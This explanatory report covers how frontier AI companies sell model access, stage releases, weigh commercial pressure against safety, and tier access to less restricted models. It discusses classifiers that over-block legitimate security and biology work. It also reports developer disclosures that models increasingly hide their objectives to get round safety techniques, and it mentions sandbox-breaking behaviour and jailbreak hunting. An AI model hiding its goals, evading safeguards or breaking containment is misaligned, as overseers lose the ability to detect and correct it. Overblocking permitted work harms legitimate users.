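# Selling access to frontier AI models: subscriptions, enterprise partners and safety decisions

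## How a frontier model reaches paying users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a handful of companies build one. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on them; Anthropic makes the Claude models; Google, Meta and xAI are among their competitors. For the most part these companies sell access, not copies. The model stays in a data centre, customers send requests to it over the internet and get answers back, and the developer can limit or cut off what any of them receives. (Some developers also publish models for anyone to download, and they lose that control when they do.)

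Because the developer keeps control of a model, it has to keep deciding who gets access, when, and whether to withdraw it. Deployment means making a model available, whether to the developer's own staff, selected partners or the public.

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion use it each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Roughly one user in twelve therefore pays. In July 2025 about 35 million people, some 5% of weekly users, had one of the two main individual plans, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030*. Part of the increase comes from a change in what OpenAI counts. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) notes that the December total combines consumers and business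 users, whereas in February 2026 OpenAI reported them separately, as more than 50 million and more than 9 million. Counted together, paying users still rose from about 60 million to 100 million in ten months.

Business use has grown faster still, at least at Anthropic. By 30 September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, and they included more than half of the Fortune 500 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). OpenAI's figure of over 2 million businesses in August 2026 isn't comparable, because it counts every firm that uses an OpenAI product, however little the firm spends (Exame, *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, 2026).

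### The four routes

Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. ChatGPT Plus is $20 and ChatGPT Pro is $200, according to Business Standard. The fee places the subscriber in an access tier, which is a group of users, sorted by plan or by vetting, who get the same model, permissions and usage limit.

The developer knows a subscriber through an account, a payment method and whatever the person types, which can amount to a great deal of information. OpenAI's "dots", for instance, are agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that can watch a subscriber's email and calendar and, with permission, sign in to websites. But a payment card is weak proof of who someone is, and even weaker proof of what they intend. A developer that holds a year of a subscriber's correspondence may still not know whether that person is asking about a software flaw because they are paid to repair it.

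With **business seats**, an employer buys accounts for its staff. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code with it (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). This figure, which is not a list price, comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

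The developer has a contract with the employer, who knows the people using the model. If a new recruit and a security engineer both use it, the developer sees only two accounts at the same company. The contract determines how much of the employees' work the developer may read or keep.

A seat can also gain new abilities without a new purchase. When OpenAI widened access to dots in December 2026, it turned them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces and charged nothing extra until 13 January 2027, Mediasat reports. A firm may therefore deploy something just because nobody there has changed a default setting. The consumer and business routes also reinforce each other. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) credits ChatGPT's consumer popularity with speeding AI into workplaces.

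An API is the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. Customers pay by the token. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines tokens as the small pieces of text, code or image that a model reads and writes. A short English word is often a single token, and a long one may take several.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable model. Microsoft lists it on its cloud platform at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for ordinary-length requests. A customer who sends a 5,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays five cents for each, or ten cents in all. Two hundred such summaries would cost $20, as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus. List prices are not the developer's costs, but the comparison shows why fixed-fee plans tend to have usage limits, which metered plans need less.

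The two companies lean on these ways of charging differently. Anthropic took in nearly five dollars from metered use in 2025 for every dollar from subscriptions, on the figures in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI draws about half its sales from individuals and half from businesses, its finance chief Sarah Friar said in November 2026, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). (A few days earlier OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put businesses at more than half, so the split is presumably close.)

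A firm can buy API access from the developer or through a cloud company, which rents out computing. The main ones are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains that the customer adds the model to its existing cloud account, and the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Reuters estimated the fee at about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through cloud companies. OpenAI began selling through Microsoft's rivals later because, Friar said, its contract with Microsoft had held it back.

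When a firm buys access directly, the developer knows which firm holds the account and can see its requests unless the contract forbids it, but usually cannot see which person made each one. If the firm buys through a cloud provider instead, that provider sits between the firm and the developer and handles the billing.

**Other firms' products.** Many people use a frontier model through a software firm's product instead of buying access from a company that makes or hosts the model. They pay the software firm, which pays for the tokens. This is an enterprise integration, a term that also covers the systems companies build for internal use. Replit, which makes tools for building software, is one such firm. In Microsoft's launch announcement, Replit's technology chief welcomed Astra's arrival on Microsoft's platform. A person who uses Astra through Replit and that platform has two companies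 between them and OpenAI. They may not know whose model they are using, and OpenAI has little direct means of identifying them.

A developer knows less about its end users when other companies sell them access. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, as summarised by NDTV Profit, that its checks on customers vary by channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out. Others do some of the work of preventing misuse. Microsoft offers its customers access controls and monitoring for Astra, but tells them that these do not replace their own responsibility to choose suitable controls. OpenAI's contracts will require prior authorisation from 20 November 2026 for any service that gives third parties direct access to its systems, according to Infobae. OpenAI introduced that rule together with measures against competitors who copy its models, so competition may be as much a reason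 for it as safety.

In practice the four routes overlap. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains that a company can set up ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's own applications for office work and programming, to use Astra on Amazon's cloud. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on every route. If a developer bans a user from its chatbot, the user can still try another company's product that runs on the same model, and whether they get access depends on that company's checks.

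### The order of a release

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model, M. This section describes the usual order in which people get access to it. Companies merge or skip some steps, and they differ in who signs off, so the job titles here are those of M's hypothetical developer.

The first step is **internal use**, when the developer's engineers use M for coding and experiments before any customer sees it. The head of research decides whether they may use it, for which tasks, and how isolated the computers must be. Although nobody pays for it, internal use is already a deployment and can go wrong. Gulf News reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after two models it was still testing had a part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

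In **the safety review**, the developer tests M and decides whether to release it and with what safeguards. Staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test how much M would help someone break into computer networks, for example. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, including the model's own refusals, monitoring, account checks, and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag or block certain kinds of requests or answers. The developer describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, typically published at launch.

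The chief executive of M's maker decides whether to release the model, on the advice of the safety staff. A framework limits the options but still leaves room for judgement, because two careful people could read M's results and disagree about whether it is safe enough. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

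**Early-access partners** are organisations that get a model before general release, to test it or to build on it. Mitchell (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* that the design company Canva was one of Astra's early users. For M, the product and sales teams propose partners and the safety staff can object. Each partner also has to decide how much to stake on a model that might arrive late or changed. Early access often overlaps with the safety review, because partners can find faults that internal testers miss, so some outsiders may be using M before anyone has formally decided to release it.

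**Vetted organisations** get capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. They apply to a trusted access programme, and the developer checks them before deciding whether to accept them. A hospital's security team might get M's full help in finding flaws in the hospital's software, while an ordinary subscriber would get a refusal. The developer sets the standard for acceptance, and a reviewer has to apply it to companies that have deadlines to meet.

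**Paying customers** get access next, one plan and one sales channel at a time. The chief executive approves the wider release, but other companies also influence when it reaches users. A cloud company schedules its own launch, a software firm decides when to switch its product to M, and an employer may keep the new model disabled until its lawyers have read the terms.

**Free users** get access last, if at all. They are by far the largest group and pay nothing, so besides safety, the developer has to consider whether it has the computing capacity to serve them.

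This step-by-step opening, with a decision before each widening, is called a staged release. Astra's was quick and went roughly as M's did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Gulf News describes the first recipients as some of the company's cybersecurity customers. Microsoft also began its own limited-access rollout at launch. Users of ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow within days, but people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan got no access. By 8 September any customer of Amazon's cloud could buy Astra in the regions where Amazon offered it.

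OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the wider rollout "in the coming days" on the same day that the first organisations got access. OpenAI could still have stopped if those organisations had found something alarming. But it had committed to the wider rollout before they had used the released model for a single day, and a pause would have meant breaking a public promise to paying customers. A staged release can have several stages but only one real decision, and from outside it is hard to tell apart from one where the company makes a new decision at each stage.

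### What a commercial interest can change

Nearly everyone involved in bringing a frontier model to paying users has a financial stake in it. The developer wants revenue, the cloud company wants its fee, the partner wants a head start on its rivals, and the subscriber wants what they paid for. These interests can affect four things.

Commercial interests can affect the release date. M could be released in March with only some of its tests finished, or in May with all of them finished, and a sales team with a contract to close in April will probably prefer March. Commercial interests can also delay a release, if a large customer would rather wait than build on something unreliable.

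Someone has to decide which customers count as "vetted organisations", and a big customer that narrowly fails to qualify has a reason to ask for an exception. A developer may also limit the number of organisations with access because it lacks the computers to serve more.

The terms of use are less visible than either. The developer can release M to the same customers on the same day with a strict or loose classifier, a low or high usage limit, and with or without the right to review how customers use it. If the classifier blocks a customer's legitimate work, the customer will ask for a looser setting, and may be right to do so.

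The final decision is whether to withdraw a model. Cancelling it before release causes disappointment and lost sales, but a year after release, thousands of products may run on it. If the developer then finds a serious flaw, switching the model off would break those products for people who have never heard of the developer, while leaving it on would expose them to the flaw.

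## What delay and harm cost a developer

A developer that holds back a finished model starts losing sales at once and can estimate roughly how much. If it releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, any cost to the developer comes later, if at all, and much of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers. Much of the argument over commercial pressure is about how large these losses are and who bears them.

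### Anthropic's income and its computing bills

The most useful public figures are Anthropic's, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. They come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and the amendments that followed in November.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter was just under $17.0 billion. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead,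 and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a much bigger number and got more attention, but it matters less here because about $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes worth more (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026).

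The cost of delaying a release depends on how much a developer must keep spending when sales stop. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and it tells investors that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances, NDTV Profit reports. It has agreed to spend roughly $250 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by thezvi. A deal with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

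Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow just to pay for computing it has already ordered, before paying salaries. It may well manage, since revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, although that was down from 144% in the second, as Nolan notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

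A developer that postpones a model still has to pay rent on its computers, so most of the revenue it loses is also lost profit.

Less is known about OpenAI. Hindustan Times gives a reported annual rate of around $40 billion, and Infobae's report of $10 billion over three months works out to the same rate. Neither figure comes from audited accounts. Anthropic's quarterly figures are also unaudited, but it published them in a document that investors can sue over.

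### Four weeks of delay, in invented numbers

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $130 million a week, and its safety team asks for four more weeks of testing. The delay would cost $520 million in sales. These figures are invented, though $130 million is about a tenth of Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter.

Suppose also that a serious incident would cost the developer $5 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Waiting pays the developer only if

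reduction in the probability of an incident × $5 billion > $520 million,

which means that the testing has to cut the probability by more than 10.4 percentage points. A cut from 15% to 3% would be worth it and a cut from 5% to 2% would not. If the probability is below 10.4% to begin with, no four-week test can pay for itself, even one that removes the danger completely.

The harm also falls on people outside the company. Suppose the total harm, including the developer's share, is $50 billion, and four weeks without the model costs society the same $520 million. Society's threshold is then 1.04 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% saves $1.5 billion on average, nearly three times the cost of the delay. A developer that cared only about profit would still reject the delay, because its own share of the saving is $150 million. It could do so without being reckless or miscalculating.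 Its threshold is ten times society's because it bears only a tenth of the harm.

Society's loss from the delay could exceed the developer's $520 million, because people usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. A hospital that would have used the model to find flaws in its software, for example, stays exposed for another month. But society's threshold would rise to the developer's 10.4 points only if society lost $5.2 billion, ten times as much as the developer.

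The assumption most worth changing is that the developer loses the whole $130 million a week. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. A company in that position can use the capacity it had set aside for the new model to sell more of the old one. If it recovers three-quarters of the lost sales that way, the delay costs it $130 million in total, its threshold drops to 2.6 points, and the cut from 5% to 2% becomes worth making on profit alone. So when a product team claims that a delay will cost half a billion dollars, somebody should ask how the developer will use that capacity during the delay.

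By the same reasoning, a developer keeps testing until another week would cost it more than it saves. Testing tends to catch the obvious faults first, so each week reduces the risk by less than the one before. For example, a model might start with a 20% chance of causing an incident, with each week of testing costing the original $130 million and removing a fifth of the remaining risk. The first week cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, which saves the developer $200 million on average. The second saves it $160 million. The third would save only $128 million, less than the week costs, so the developer launches after two weeks with a 12.8% chance of an incident. If the developer counted everyone's harm, testing would stay worthwhile for thirteen weeks, and the risk at launch would be about 1.1%.

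Real decisions are harder, mostly because nobody knows the probabilities. In the four-week example, an estimate of 11 points favours waiting and an estimate of 9 favours launching. A safety team can rarely measure precisely enough to tell the two apart, so someone who badly wants to launch can choose the lower estimate without arguing against safety.

### How much of the harm comes back to the developer

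Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), describe three things that can make a company bear the cost of unsafe products: the market, legal liability and regulation. In the example, each moves the developer's $5 billion closer to the $50 billion. Anthropic's prospectus contains some evidence on how well they work.

Market pressure for safety is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm. A bank will notice if a model corrupts its records, but it is much less likely to notice or care that the same model would help a stranger design a weapon. Anthropic does tell investors that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and its results. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company also says that it may discover some capabilities only after release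 and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense".

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure probably includes rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, so it is not a measure of dangerous use. Still, Anthropic would have given up this revenue if it had enforced its terms perfectly.

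Liability could have a larger effect. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If courts made the developer in the example pay half of the $50 billion, its threshold would fall from 10.4 points to 2.08. The developer would then choose the four weeks of testing even without a law about release dates.

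Liability makes a developer careful only as long as the developer can pay the damages. Anthropic says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Having no insurance should make a company more careful, because it can't pass the loss on. But once the damages exceed everything the company owns, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra and the victims bear the rest, so liability does least to deter the disasters that worry people most.

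A regulator can fine a developer for skipping tests, or require the tests. Anthropic lists regulation among its business risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that an incident involving any frontier AI, including another company's, could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Competitors would therefore bear some of the harm that a careless developer doesn't, which gives them a selfish reason to want it to be careful.

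As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty lets its directors consider some of the harm that falls on outsiders, but doesn't specify how much weight to give that harm. Investors may value the shares lower because of the duty, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), although the founders' voting control limits what unhappy shareholders can do.

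Some of the risk factors describe harm that money can't make good. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) could undermine the safety research meant to detect it. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Nolan quotes these passages in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Rijo reports that Anthropic also says in the November amendment that it may "imminently" meet its own safety framework's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in progress, which would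 trigger extra safety rules. If all this is right, a developer's estimate of the probability of an incident will become less reliable as it becomes more important.

Commentators disagree about how seriously to take these warnings. The State of AI points out that risk factors, unlike a worried blog post, carry legal liability. But companies are mostly held liable for leaving risks out, so they lose little by listing every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The 93 pages of risks are good evidence that Anthropic knows about these problems, but they reveal little about what it would give up to avoid them.

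### When a rival is close

So far the developer in the example has had no competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that competition can weaken developers' incentives to be careful and create a collective action problem. All of them might prefer that everyone took more care, but each fears falling behind if it acts first. They are more likely to cooperate when each trusts the others to do the same and would lose little if that trust were misplaced.

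Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a harsher version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

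Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − d, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − d to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as es is no bigger than d, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is d/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader runs at a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can be perfectly safe.

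Armstrong and his co-authors also found that having more teams can make the race more dangerous, and that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. The second finding, which they call surprising, makes sense because a leading team that learns its lead is narrow has a reason to cut corners on safety.

Selling chatbots isn't much like Armstrong's race. The market has no finish line, several companies can make money at once, and customers who leave can come back. For an ordinary launch, the invented $520 million is probably a better guide than d/e. But thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company that believes this is closer to Armstrong's race than you would guess from its price list.

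Competition also affects how much a delay protects the public. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally capable model with no extra testing, and anyone who would misuse the first developer's model would use the rival's instead. If the first developer delays its release for four weeks of testing, it avoids the blame but hardly protects the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument after the company removed a pause commitment from its safety framework in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes him telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

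The argument that delay prevents no harm because a rival would release a similar model anyway holds only if the rival is ready, its model is just as dangerous, and its schedule doesn't depend on what the first developer does. The last condition often fails, because companies cite each other as the reason they can't wait. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival and the model.

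Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down together. In a September 2026 essay he wrote that if it used an extra year or two for safety work, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", Moran reports. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. But on the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise didn't mention what rivals do or specify who decides what is necessary. Perhaps Anthropic would hold back a model it judged unsafe but still refuse to slow its research in general.

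### The case for selling and the case against

Anthropic defends commercial success by arguing that it lets the company afford to be cautious. Amodei says that Anthropic has shown "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", Observer reports, and on listing day he said that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) had already argued that some safety research needs the most capable models, which are expensive to build.

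OpenAI puts more weight on learning from deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it said that it could not foresee every way people would use or abuse its systems, and that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making them safer. On this view, a developer that tries to perfect a model in private will miss problems that emerge only when millions of people use it.

The best-known statement of the opposite case came from Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently did not think that every company with products to sell had the same problem.

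Later critics have said much the same of Anthropic. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and then left, said the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

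The claim that revenue pays for safety supports having a business, but it is a weak argument for launching a given model in March instead of April. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $520 million is about a third of one per cent of that. No safety project at Anthropic depends on four weeks of sales, though one might at a start-up with half a year's cash left. Sales growth also doesn't show how much of the revenue reaches safety research.

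Amodei is right that financial strength makes waiting easier, but the effect may not last. Companies that can raise money tend to spend it in advance. Anthropic's commitments grew from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in the eight days between its November amendments, and each new contract adds to the costs that revenue from next year's models must cover.

OpenAI's argument holds when faults show up quickly, do limited damage and can be undone. If a model gives bad tax advice, users complain and the developer fixes it. But fixing a model can't undo the theft of a database, and a misaligned model that hides its objectives may prompt no complaints for the developer to learn from. Anthropic's admission that some capabilities appear only after release supports both sides, because it means that private testing isn't enough and that customers are in effect part of the test. OpenAI's argument favours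 releasing gradually, with time to act on what early users find, and doesn't justify expanding quickly from a hundred organisations to a hundred million subscribers.

Anthropic's statements to investors suggest why the problem Leike described with computing power would persist. If customers want more than the company can serve, every chip that runs a safety experiment could be earning money instead. Safety teams may still get the chips they need, but they have to keep competing with paying customers for them, and the company gives up more revenue each time as demand grows.

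The complaint is weaker where caution is part of what customers buy. A bank or a hospital may pay extra for a model that doesn't leak records or act without permission, in which case product and safety staff want the same thing. They disagree about harms to third parties and about safeguards that hinder paying customers.

Companies sometimes accept a loss to keep a restriction. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to lift its restriction on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The company kept the restriction and was still fighting the designation in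 court when it filed to sell its shares.

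## Dividing access between free users, subscribers and vetted organisations

A developer releasing a model has to decide who gets which parts of it. It can sort people by what they pay, or by who they are and what they want the model for. It can also give everyone the model but block certain capabilities for most of them, or cap how much each person uses. Most releases mix all of these. The reasons can be hard to tell from outside, because a developer short of computing power and one worried about hackers may both start with a small group.

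Developers have released models in steps since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. At each step everyone got the same files, and OpenAI couldn't take them back. Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should keep the model and let people use it through an interface the developer controls. Developers need that control to give different groups of users different levels of access.

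### What a payment shows

Charging for a feature reduces the number of people who use it, leaves a billing record that investigators can follow, and makes it a little harder for someone to come back after a ban. But it doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do with the feature.

xAI tried a paywall as a safeguard in January 2026. Users of X, the social network it owns, had been asking its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Grok posted the results in public. On 9 January it began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, although free users could still do so through Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office objected that xAI had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and Ofcom,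 the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January.

Two days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X kept the paywall as an extra layer, saying it would help hold abusers accountable. The new block also had gaps. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

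The paywall probably did some good. Suppose a feature has a million users, of whom 1,000 abuse it, and a subscription requirement keeps 5% of the ordinary users and 20% of the abusers, who want the feature more. The number of abusers drops from 1,000 to 200. But they now make up 0.4% of users instead of 0.1%, and each of them is a paying customer, so the developer loses money whenever it bans one. (These numbers are invented.)

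Whether an 80% reduction is good enough depends on the harm. Most of the damage from abusive pictures comes from many people acting on a whim, so each person who gives up means less harm to victims. A $20 monthly fee won't stop someone planning to break into a bank's network. A developer can reasonably use price to reduce casual misuse, but if one determined person could use a capability dangerously, the developer needs to block it or vet the people who want access.

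### Fable and Mythos, one model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one new model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for security work.

Both versions, Fable and Mythos, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A customer therefore can't get Mythos instead of Fable by paying a higher price. Anthropic earns no more per token when it approves an application, though an approved firm may well use more tokens.

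Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in all the others Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

Anthropic said openly that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. With a few more months, it might have built classifiers that could distinguish vaccine research from attempts to make poison. The wish to launch early made the safeguards stricter, and they blocked some customers' harmless work.

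Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only something inside the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic most fears a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without finding it, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

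Widening the margin means that more harmless requests get flagged. US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable, and when the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The people blocked are often the ones the safeguards are meant to protect. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case involving an earlier model, Opus 4.7. A security writer was analysing a worm that stole login credentials, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain how it worked. Claude Code was one of the programs the worm targeted. The model's classifiers blocked the request, and the reply linked to an application form for security professionals.

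Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September in response to such complaints. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Anthropic said that 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

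Fable 5.2 followed later in the year, with about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If these percentages are comparable with the September ones, which isn't certain, users who met 100 cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5 would meet about 16 with Fable 5.2, and users who met 100 biology blocks would meet about nine.

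So far the changes have mostly gone the way customers wanted, which is roughly what you would expect whether or not they were wise. A programmer whose work gets blocked will complain and may switch to a competitor, but someone whose harmful request gets past a classifier has no reason to report it. A developer that adjusts its safeguards in response to feedback will therefore tend to loosen them, unless someone is assigned to look for the requests the classifier missed.

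### Who gets the less restricted version

By version 5.2, organisations could apply for Mythos through two schemes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides the cybersecurity scheme into three tiers. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | People covered | Target for a decision |
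|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

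An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. The ID ties the account to a real person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. But it doesn't show what the person will do, and a criminal without a record could pass the check.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of past conduct, which is harder to fake. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A front company could meet these requirements, but whoever set it up would have to start a year ahead and recruit qualified accomplices.

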